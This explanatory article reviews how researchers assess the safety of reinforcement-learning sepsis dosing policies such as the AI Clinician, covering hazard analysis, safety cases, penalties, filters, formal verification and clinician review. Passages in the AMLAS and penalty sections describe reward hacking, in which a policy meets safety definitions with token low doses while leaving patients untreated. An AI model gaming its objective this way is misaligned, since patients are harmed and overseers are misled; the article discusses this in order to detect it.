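Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then applied SHARD, a technique descended from safety reviews of chemical plants. Analysts take each step of a workflow and consider five ways it could go wrong: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors the team listed six hazards:

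- The patient receives no vasopressor.
- The patient receives a vasopressor unnecessarily.
- The patient receives the wrong vasopressor.
- The patient receives the wrong dose.
- The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next.
- The vasopressor arrives late.

The word "early" was left out because researchers are still studying whether starting vasopressors earlier helps. This omission leaves a gap for learned policies, which may recommend starting early. The OVISS rule, for example, would have started vasopressin earlier than doctors did.

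The team next traced each hazard back through the workflow. They found 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose. Six arise while staff give the drug, such as a kinked line or a nurse's calculation error. Three arise in the doctor's decision, such as accepting a sharp change because of automation bias. Five lie in the model's design and training, and five in the data it receives, such as another patient's test results. Retraining can address only the design and training causes, so the hospital has to control the rest.

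### A requirement that the first policy failed

Because norepinephrine acts and wears off quickly, a sharp drop in dose can cause acute low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Jia and colleagues therefore required that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements covered the model's inputs, reward and settings, the cost function used in training, and the choice of patients.

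The test counted patients whose vasopressor dose changed by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step. The five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a move between no vasopressor and the top level qualified. Among 2,160 test patients, doctors made such changes for 60 (3%), and the original policy recommended them for 756 (35%).

The researchers then made two changes. They gave the model an extra input, the change in dose relative to the previous step, and they added a term to the cost function:

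λ · max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0)

Here ΔV is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. After retraining, the policy recommended a sudden change in 170 patients (8%), a reduction of 77.5%.

Jia and colleagues considered the requirement met, but the new rate is still nearly three times the doctors'. "Close to clinician practice" gives no figure, so reviewers could disagree about whether the result passes. A stage gate would need a limit fixed in advance. The threshold also misses a jump from the second-lowest level to the highest, which comes to 0.746 and is neither counted nor penalized. The test patients' recorded condition reflected the doses their doctors gave, so the rate could differ in patients treated according to the policy.

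Other researchers have since considered the same hazard. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) treats excessive doses and abrupt changes as unsafe actions.

### Recording the argument in a safety case

The safety case by Jia and colleagues starts from the claim that the risk of giving fluid and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. It splits this into a claim for each treatment, then splits the vasopressor claim by hazard. For the hazard of a sudden change in dose, separate claims cover staff checks and training, the infusion pump, the patient data, and the model's design, evaluation and interpretability. The evaluation claim rests on the counts of 60, 756 and 170 patients.

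The team drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format in which rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Diamonds mark the fluid claim and the claim covering the other vasopressor hazards, so a regulator can see at once that the argument covers only one hazard in detail.

The researchers also drew bow-tie diagrams, which place the causes of a hazard on one side, its consequences on the other and the safeguards in between. The diagrams help a team notice when several causes depend on the same safeguard. For example, a doctor's final check protects against every error in the model, but automation bias could weaken that protection against all of them at once.

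### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of work into a general method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages, and the team can return to an earlier stage whenever a test fails. The last column of the table below applies the stages to a sepsis policy.

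| Stage | What the team does | Example for sepsis dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Advice must not leave severe low blood pressure untreated |
| Safety requirements | Translates them into measurable performance and robustness | Set a pressure threshold, a minimum treatment and a permitted failure rate |
| Data management | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include enough patients with very low pressure |
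| Model learning | Trains and tests candidate models and logs the design choices | Record the reward and any penalties |
| Verification | Tests the chosen model on data kept apart from development | Count unsafe recommendations in unseen records |
| Deployment | Integrates the model and tests the whole system | Check the link to the hospital's records |

Each stage ends with a section of the safety case, for which AMLAS supplies a template. The process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake.

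AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the wider system and assumes they are correct. If the hazard analysis missed something, a team could complete every stage and still produce a well-documented safety argument that omits a hazard. The guidance also focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples. One of its examples turns the need to detect pedestrians into a limit on the size of the box a model draws around them. A dosing policy has no known correct answer to compare with, and the danger of a dose may depend on the doses before and after it.

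*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to deal with this. The adapted method assesses sequences of actions and replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see. The method also includes a check for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour.

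In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of trips and stay in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps. Over 500 random trials, it met both requirements on average, with a 60.8% success rate and 15.5 steps in the zones. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, where the danger was greatest, it failed both, with a 57.6% success rate and 23.5 steps in the zones.

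Developers of a sepsis policy have no simulator of comparable quality, so they have to find dangerous situations in past records, as the AI Clinician team did in 2022.

### Four unsafe scenarios for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Because doctors do not agree on correct dosing, the team used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios in which a patient probably received far too little or far too much of one or both treatments. They then searched 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III database for each scenario. Two scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

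| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and fluid of 20 ml/hour or less | 29,089 (3%) | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: excess vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg | Top vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 (12%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
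| C: fluid withheld | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (under 0.1%) | 356 (54%) |
| D: excess fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Top fluid level, above 240 ml/hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37%) |

The team compared the clinicians' choices with those of the original policy, and then with those of a policy retrained to avoid the four scenarios.

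| Source of the decision | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Reduction from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% | 1,410 (7%) |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% | 2,560 (12%) |

The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. This may be because some decisions can meet two definitions at once, or it may be a misprint.

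The original policy made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant. The significance test treats every decision as independent, but many decisions come from the same patient, so the evidence is weaker than the test results imply. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe choices, so a policy could make fewer unsafe choices overall while doing worse in a rare scenario such as C. A safety requirement should therefore set a separate limit for each scenario.

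### When an "unsafe" choice was reasonable

Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases where blood pressure fell below 55. Either they made serious mistakes very often or the definition of an unsafe choice covers much reasonable care. Festor and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would receive the unsafe choice. In scenario A, these patients tended to have lower organ failure scores and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, they tended to be sicker, and the researchers suggest that staff may have left some of them on a high dose by mistake after their pressure recovered.

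Other reasons are missing from the data. After some brain haemorrhages the arteries go into spasm, and doctors raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing to the brain. Under Scenario B, that treatment would count as unsafe. Scenario A would also count any end-of-life patients whom the exclusions missed. The thresholds are uncertain too. *Artificial intelligence in health care* says a single blood pressure target is not appropriate in sepsis, and Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for fluid volume.

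Missing context affects the policy as well as the count. A policy that cannot detect arterial spasm may recommend less vasopressor for a patient who needs a high pressure, and the test would record this as an improvement. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives a similar example involving fluid. Electronic records do not capture the fluid a patient loses unnoticed, so a system may advise more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient is waterlogged.

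The 12% reduction is in decisions that match the four definitions, and nobody knows how many of those decisions would have harmed a patient. The study did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions because that would have required off-policy evaluation, which is difficult.

### Why a penalty leaves some unsafe advice in place

Festor and colleagues retrained the policy with 30 points subtracted from the reward for every unsafe decision in the training records. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy's behaviour.

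Zhao's warning that an algorithm can incur a penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere applies here. Suppose survival is still worth +100 and death −100, as in the 2018 version, and the model estimates survival at 70% with an unsafe dose and 60% with a safe one. The unsafe dose is then worth 40 and the safe dose 20. The 30-point penalty lowers the unsafe dose to 10, so the policy switches to the safe one. If the model instead estimated survival at 80% with the unsafe dose, that dose would be worth 60 before the penalty and 30 after it, and the policy would still recommend it. Ignoring later penalties and the discount, the policy recommends an unsafe dose whenever its estimated survival rate is more than 15 percentage points higher than the safe dose's. In states with few patients, an estimated difference of that size can arise by chance.

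Grouping patients into states can reduce the penalty further. The original AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a state, although some may be above a threshold and others below it. If two-fifths of the patients in a state have a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment there is 12 points.

Raising the penalty would suppress more unsafe advice, but it would also increase the incentive to exploit the definitions. In scenario A, for example, even the smallest vasopressor dose avoids the penalty, whether or not it restores the patient's pressure. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor. Festor and colleagues suggest it may be correcting untreated low pressure, but reward hacking would produce the same increase. Clinicians could examine cases just outside each definition to find out which explanation is right.

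The study also concludes that safety improved with little loss of performance. The estimated value of the policy was 99.5 before retraining and 90 afterwards, compared with 0 for clinicians. The first two figures use different rewards. The original policy's score reflects survival alone, while the retrained policy's score also includes the penalties. Ignoring the discount:

value = survival reward − 30 × (expected unsafe decisions per patient)

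A difference of 9.5 points corresponds to about 0.32 unsafe decisions per patient. At the retrained policy's rate of 1.9%, a patient with 18 decision points would have about 0.35 unsafe decisions. The penalties alone could therefore explain the whole difference, but the figures are also consistent with a modest loss or gain in survival. The team could have separated the effect of the penalties from any change in survival by scoring both policies on survival alone and reporting unsafe decisions separately.

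The values are also implausible. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means that 0.25% of patients die, and the clinicians' value of 0 means that half die. The 2018 paper's figure for clinicians implied a mortality of about 22%. Estimates this far from clinical experience cannot show that the recommender stays as effective under the safety constraints.

### Hard limits, runtime filters and formal verification

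Developers use hard limits and runtime filters to block unsafe recommendations. Formal verification instead calculates how often a policy would lead to a specified event.

| Method | When it applies | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | During training | Nothing about any single recommendation | Past records reveal the benefit of each dose |
| Hard limit | Whenever the policy chooses a dose | No recommendation exceeds the limit | The readings are correct, and no patient needs a dose beyond the limit |
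| Runtime filter | Just before the advice appears | Each displayed dose passes the coded checks, provided that one can | The readings are correct, and the replacement dose suits the patient |
| Formal verification | Before use | An exact probability for a specified event | Patients move between a fixed set of states with known probabilities |

A hard limit removes certain doses from the policy's choices. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* proposes a simple way to enforce such limits while a policy is running, and tests it on sepsis and diabetes. Choosing the limit is difficult. A cap on changes in vasopressor dose would prevent the jumps that Jia and colleagues found, but it could also cause another hazard on the same list, late treatment, for a patient whose blood pressure has just collapsed.

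A runtime filter checks each recommendation and replaces any that breaks a rule. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combined such a filter with penalties during training. The study used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark derived from the Boston records, and four rules based on the 2021 international sepsis guidelines. With penalties alone, the policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest among the methods compared. Adding the filter reduced the rate to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions.

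The filter enforced the rules much better in this comparison, but it changed a fifth of the decisions, so doctors would be seeing the advice of a different policy. The simulated survival of 78.4% that Zhang and Mi report is for the penalised policy, and the filtered version needs its own evaluation. The remaining violations also need an explanation. Perhaps no available dose satisfies all four rules in some states, in which case the software should display no dose and tell the doctor why.

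Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied formal verification to the same benchmark, which has 717 states. Once the policy is fixed, each state has known probabilities of leading to the others. The probability of survival from state *s*, written *p*(*s*), then satisfies

*p*(*s*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) · *p*(*s*′)

where π(*s*) is the recommended dose, the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *p* is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The software solves these equations for all states together. In a small example from the paper, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a second state, from which 80% of patients survive. Overall survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. The calculation covers every possible course of illness in the model, so it has no sampling error of the kind that affects off-policy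 evaluation.

Gross found that survival in the benchmark ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best. Survival of 87.5% corresponds to a value of 75 on a scale from −100 to +100. A 2022 study reported a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician policy, well above that maximum, although both studies used the same database and measured survival at 90 days.

Gross also trained a policy that reached the maximum of 87.5% and examined which inputs most influenced its choices. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust recent treatment based only slightly on the patient's condition. This works in the benchmark, where past doses and severity are correlated, but could fail in a hospital with different prescribing habits.

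During training, a "shield" replaced any dose that was not optimal for survival in the model. Gross calls the result a safe policy, but the shield enforced no clinical limits like those in the four scenarios. The same software could calculate how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low pressure, which is close to scenario A. The answer would apply to groups of patients, because the model represents each clinical state by its average values. A state with an average pressure of 60 could include patients at 50, whom the software would treat the same as the rest. The probabilities come from records of care given between 2001 and 2012 and carry any confounding in those records, and Gross warns against using the results to guide medical practice.

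## Having clinicians review the recommendations

Tests based on a hazard analysis can only catch dangers that somebody has defined. A clinician who reads a recommended dose next to the patient's notes may see that it makes no sense for a reason no rule covers. Expert review lets clinicians catch such errors before the advice can affect any patient. In open inspection, clinicians look for implausible recommendations and help the developers trace the cause. In structured scoring, a panel rates a sample of recommendations to estimate how often the policy gives bad advice.

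### Trajectory inspection

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its predictions with the medical records of individual patients. To model how patients respond to treatment, they used the system's frequencies of moves between states. They started from a patient's state, applied the policy's dose and drew the next state at random from those frequencies, repeating this until the model predicted survival or death, or 20 steps had passed. They generated five of these simulated courses of illness, called roll-outs, for each patient they examined.

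The team searched in two ways for patients whose recommended treatment was likely to reflect a flaw. The first search found 15 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended dose no more than 1% of the time. In the state the team picked, most of the patients' readings were normal. Clinicians most often gave these patients no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, roughly enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg/kg/min, which clinicians had chosen 6 times out of 632. In the second search, the team looked for patients whose predicted outcome was much better than their actual one.

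One case found in the search for aggressive advice was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, the policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, although her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced them. Radiology had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and the doctors gave her diuretics to remove the excess. She went home five days after the operation.

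Her roll-outs were also implausible. In two of the five, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of the roll-outs she left while still on the drug. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them for a while before discharge. The simulated drug also barely changed her blood pressure by the next 4-hour step, although real vasopressors raise it within half an hour.

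The search for surprisingly good outcomes found a man who had collapsed with pneumonia and a large lung tumour. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, and he died. In all five roll-outs, the model predicted that he would survive 90 days with only modest doses of fluid and vasopressor. Neither treats lung cancer, and the model had no information about the tumour.

### Tracing the flaws to their causes

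Oddities in two patients are not enough to show that a model is wrong in general, so Ji and colleagues turned each one into a question they could check on the whole dataset.

The stays ended too soon because of how the original developers had prepared the data. Their records stop after 20 steps, and if a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the code added a final move straight to survival or death. The model does not track time, so it spreads these endings over the whole stay instead of placing them at step 20. Suppose 100 patients all remain in intensive care for the full 20 steps. The data then contain 2,000 steps and 100 endings, and the model learns a 5% chance of ending at every step. It predicts that 23% of these patients will leave within the first five steps, although none did. Ji and colleagues found the same bias when they simulated the clinicians' own doses, so the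 fault lies in the patient model, not the policy.

The algorithm recommended high vasopressor doses partly because it relied on small samples. All six patients who had received the aggressive dose in the bypass patient's state survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had received the usual one. The algorithm therefore rated the aggressive dose higher, at 100% survival against 92%. But if both doses had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients in a group that size would still survive about 60% of the time.

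This was a common pattern. The researchers examined the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended dose, which together account for 26% of the training data. On average, each state had 6.4 observations of the policy's choice and 154.5 of the clinicians' most common choice. In 99 of those states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, and a large dose in 49. Critics had predicted this kind of error from the algorithm's design.

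The third oddity, discharge on vasopressors, probably has two causes. The records keep only the highest dose in each 4-hour step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step still appears to leave on it. The artificial endings at step 20 also include patients who were still receiving treatment. Among training patients who left and survived, 4.9% ended on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% in the roll-outs.

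A developer could fix many of these problems by treating a stay as unfinished when it continues past the end of the record, requiring data from more patients to support each recommended dose, and recording the last dose in each step as well as the highest. The AI Clinician's original evaluation gave a favourable score and did not reveal any of these problems.

The method has weaknesses. Searching for extreme cases is an efficient way to find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are. Reviewers who know that a patient recovered may be too quick to call aggressive treatment unnecessary, so they should first see only the notes available at the time of the decision. Roll-outs require a model of the patient, which some reinforcement-learning methods don't build.

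Reviewing cases can also raise doubts about whether some patients belong in the data. The published extracts from the bypass patient's notes contain no mention of infection. The dataset's definition of sepsis requires antibiotics, laboratory tests for infection and signs of organ dysfunction, and a patient could perhaps meet all three criteria after routine heart surgery.

### A policy built to be inspected

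The AI Clinician has 750 states, far too many for a clinician to examine one by one. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy small enough to check in full. The policy gives advice on hypotension (low blood pressure) only when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg and clinicians have treated similar patients differently. It recommends no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both fluid and a vasopressor, without specifying doses.

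To find these situations, the team took 15,653 intensive care stays from the Boston database, held out a quarter for testing and trained a measure of similarity on the other 11,739:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*w* ⊙ *x* − *w* ⊙ *x*′‖²)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two patients' recorded conditions, and the weights *w* set how much each variable counts. The similarity is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 the more they differ. The program learned the weights by predicting what clinicians would do, so it gives most weight to the variables that seem to drive their decisions. Two patients count as neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95, and a treatment counts as an option if at least 20 neighbours received it. A decision point is a moment with two or more options.

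A clustering algorithm then grouped the decision points. It split any group in which patients on different treatments also differed markedly in their condition, because comparing those treatments would be unfair. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions", and ordinary reinforcement learning chose a treatment for each. Every option had been given to at least 20 similar patients, so the policy avoids recommendations based on only six survivors. It can also recommend only what clinicians already do fairly often.

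Clinicians examined the average readings in each region, the recommendation, and what had happened after each treatment. Their comments on earlier versions had led the team to add variables and to restrict the policy to pressures below 65. The team trained three versions of the policy, each with a different reward: survival, a low estimated risk of death, or higher blood pressure.

| Region | Patients | Clinicians' usual choice | Policy's recommendation | Assessment |
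|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pressure slightly low, most other readings unremarkable | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | No treatment, in two of the three versions | Plausible, since doctors may be reacting to the pressure alone |
| 6 and 7 | Already on high doses, and needing a lot of oxygen in region 6 | A vasopressor, with or without fluid | Both | Doubtful, because more fluid could enter the lungs |
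| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressures, high lactate | Divided | No treatment, in two of the three versions | Needs investigation |

The advice for regions 17 and 18 resembles leaving low blood pressure untreated, which the AI Clinician team had classed as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients often died whatever their doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. A reviewer can spot such advice at once in a list of 19 recommendations, but could easily miss it in a policy with hundreds of states.

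The team also tried to find out why doctors had departed from the policy's recommendations. They read the progress notes of 50 such patients and found plans like "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for particular decisions. Reviewers of old records therefore have to guess what the original doctor was thinking. They may wrongly fault the policy for leaving out something the doctor did not consider either, or excuse it for missing something that was obvious at the bedside.

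### Scoring a sample of recommendations

Zhang and colleagues reported their clinical assessments separately for each region. A stage gate requires a number, which a clinician panel can provide if the cases it reviews are representative of all the policy's recommendations.

A random sample is representative, but most of its cases will be easy ones in which nobody would give a vasopressor, and few will be dangerous. For example, Festor and colleagues found very low arterial pressure together with low central venous pressure at only 661 of 984,269 decision points, so a random sample of 150 has about a one-in-ten chance of including one.

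Developers can instead divide the cases into groups and sample the important ones more heavily. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of the AI Clinician, selected 12 of its 24 scenarios this way, taking three patients from each of four categories. The categories depended on whether the system's fluid and vasopressor doses resembled those the patients' doctors had given.

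If the review sample over-represents some kinds of decision, the overall rate of unsafe recommendations must be reweighted to reflect how often each kind occurs in use. Suppose that 3% of decisions involve very low blood pressure, and that a panel reviews 100 of those and 100 others. It finds 10 unsafe recommendations in the low-pressure group and 1 in the other. The raw rate is 11 out of 200, or 5.5%. The estimated rate in use is 0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.3%. The developer should also report the 10% rate, because it shows where the policy is dangerous.

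Reviewers may be harsher or more lenient when they know that advice comes from a machine, so researchers hide the source. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Medical Information Generated by ChatGPT and Gemini*, seven intensive care doctors scored two chatbots' answers to questions on sepsis, with the products labelled "AI-Platform-1" and "AI-Platform-2". The labels hid which chatbot wrote each answer but still revealed that both were machines. A dosing panel should see the policy's doses and real doctors' doses in the same format. Rounding both sets of doses keeps the figures from revealing the source, since a doctor is far more likely to order 500 ml or a litre than 848 ml.

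The chatbot study used a three-point scale of correct and complete, correct but incomplete or inaccurate, and incorrect. This worked because published guidelines supplied the right answers. A dosing panel has no answer key, so its scale has to separate danger from mere difference of opinion, as in this example:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The reviewer would give this dose or one close to it. |
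| Defensible | The reviewer would choose differently, but a competent colleague might choose this. |
| Unsafe | The reviewer expects harm that ordinary care would avoid. |
| Cannot judge | The record lacks something the reviewer needs. |

Reviewers should rate the fluid and vasopressor recommendations separately, because one can be sensible and the other dangerous. If reviewers often report that they lack the information to judge a recommendation, that would suggest the policy lacks it too.

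### When reviewers disagree

Researchers usually have several clinicians rate the same cases independently and then measure how well they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. The team behind *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tried out six simulated sepsis cases on doctors before its main experiment and found 93% agreement with the intended labels of safe and unsafe. If half the labels are "unsafe", two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, and 93% is impressive. But suppose that two reviewers each call 5% of a policy's recommendations unsafe, choosing them at random. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

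κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of 0.86 in the balanced case and 0.26 in the unbalanced one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The panel also needs a rule for combining votes. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently recognises 80% of unsafe doses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If two votes are needed to call a dose unsafe, the panel catches 90% of the unsafe doses and wrongly flags under 1% of the safe ones. If one vote is enough, the panel catches 99% of the unsafe doses but wrongly flags 14% of the safe ones. For a safety check, the reviewers could discuss their reasons whenever at least one of them flags a dose, and then make the final decision.

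### Including real clinicians' decisions

An expert panel's assessment of the policy means little unless the panel also assesses ordinary care. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its system learned to imitate the diagnoses and test orders of primary care clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, and does not use reinforcement learning.

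Ten clinicians reviewed lists of diagnoses for 799 past visits without knowing whether each list came from one of two versions of the model or from the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked each diagnosis they disagreed with and added any that were missing. Even when the list came from the clinician, they had a median of one objection per visit. A developer who required a panel to have no objections would therefore be setting a standard that practising clinicians do not meet.

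The researchers decided in advance to call the model equivalent to clinicians if the average difference was less than one objection per visit. The main version's diagnoses met this criterion, drawing an average of 0.31 more objections per visit than the clinicians' (90% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53), but its test orders did not, drawing 1.3 more (1.0 to 1.6).

The interval for diagnoses excludes zero, so reviewers probably did object to the model's diagnoses more often. The result still counted as equivalent because the difference fell within the permitted margin, which was as large as the typical number of objections. A panel that reviews doses should therefore base its margin on the harm it is willing to tolerate. Streiffer and colleagues also gave each visit to a single reviewer, which let them cover more visits but left no way to measure how often two reviewers would have agreed.

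### The Clinician Turing Test

The same research group is applying this approach to intensive care. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of AVA, the AI ventilator assistant, which recommends treatment for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The test is named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a judge can tell a machine from a person.

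The team aims to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals. Each reads nine written cases based on real patients, each with a treatment plan. For every clinician and case, the researchers choose at random, with equal probability, whether the plan comes from AVA or from the care the patient received. The clinician judges which source the plan came from. They also answer secondary questions about whether the plan is safe and appropriate, and how confident they are about the source.

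Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. An equivalence test requires evidence that accuracy is close to this figure, so AVA passes only if the entire confidence interval for accuracy lies within a margin fixed beforehand. With a margin of 5 points, for example, the interval would have to fall between 45% and 55%. An ordinary significance test could not establish that clinicians are guessing, because a small study might fail to detect a real difference. If 3,150 answers were independent, the 90% interval would extend about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. Answers from one clinician, or about one case, tend to be similar, so the analysis allows for differences between clinicians and between cases.

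Angeli Gazola and colleagues call a pass "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness", but the main measure does not support so strong a claim. Suppose that 4% of AVA's plans are so dangerous that every clinician recognises them as a machine's, while the rest look exactly like human plans. Clinicians would correctly identify the source of 52% of AVA's plans and 50% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 51%. AVA could easily pass even though 4% of its plans were dangerous.

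A system could also fail because its advice was better than usual care and therefore recognisable. The secondary safety ratings avoid both problems and would be a better basis for a stage gate.

According to the protocol, results were expected in 2026, but none appear to have been published by early October. The study's registration, as copied by Syfrah (2025) and last updated in February 2026, gave 1 May 2026 as the completion date and listed no results. It also specifies eight cases for each clinician, four from each source, whereas the protocol specifies nine. The PAIR Center, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that developed AVA, lists the work as in progress on its project page, *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*.

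The public descriptions of AVA do not say that it learned by reinforcement learning. In a conference summary, PAIR Center (2025) reports that the team trained it across seven health systems, without pooling their data, to recommend twelve ventilator settings at once. The protocol refers to its "predictive performance", which suggests that it was trained to predict clinicians' choices, like the group's primary care model. If so, the test suits AVA well because AVA was built to resemble clinicians, but it would suit the AI Clinician much less.

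### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose that a panel reviews *n* independent recommendations and finds none unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe advice is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out an unsafe recommendation rate of 2% or higher, a panel must review about 150 cases and find no unsafe recommendations.

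| Cases, all clean | Highest unsafe rate still plausible | Chance that a policy with a 1% unsafe rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 91% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost none |

As the last column shows, a policy whose true rate of unsafe recommendations is 1%, half the permitted 2%, would still fail a 150-case review nearly four times out of five if no unsafe recommendations were allowed. Allowing one in 236 cases gives the same protection against a 2% rate and raises that policy's chance of passing from 22% to 32%. The developer must choose the number of cases and permitted failures before the review begins. Otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked acceptable.

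The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe recommendation. If they recognise 80%, 150 cases with none flagged as unsafe rule out only unsafe recommendation rates above about 2.5%. The panel would need about 186 such cases to rule out rates above 2%.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, which is rarely true of intensive care records. If the 150 cases are five decisions from each of 30 patients, and decisions about the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 150 cases then count as about 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6%.

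Adding reviewers makes the verdict on each plan more reliable, but a more precise estimate of the policy's unsafe rate requires more cases. If all 350 clinicians in the Turing test rated the same nine AVA plans and found them safe, the study would have thousands of ratings but only nine plans, and the upper bound on the rate of unsafe plans would still be 28%.

A 2% limit is also loose for a system that gives advice every four hours. Ruling out a rate as high as one in a thousand takes 3,000 cases with no dangerous recommendations, more than most panels could review. For rare dangers, developers have to rely on automated checks of all the records, while the panel concentrates on problems that can't be written as such checks.

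### What agreement with clinicians can show

Researchers often report the share of decisions in which a policy's choice matches the clinician's. This measure needs no panel, but a policy can score well on it without being useful. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, clinicians gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor in 83% of hourly steps. A program that never recommended either treatment would therefore agree with them 83% of the time and disagree only when they had decided to treat.

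Developers can also raise agreement directly by training a policy to imitate clinicians. In a 2025 workshop paper, doing so reportedly increased agreement from 0.231 to 0.906. If these are shares of decisions, the policy disagreed with clinicians on 9% of decisions, down from 77%. The policy is then easier to review because a panel can concentrate on the 9%, but higher agreement does not show that patients would do better. A policy that always agreed with clinicians would make the same mistakes and produce the same outcomes, so any improvement has to come from decisions on which the two differ.

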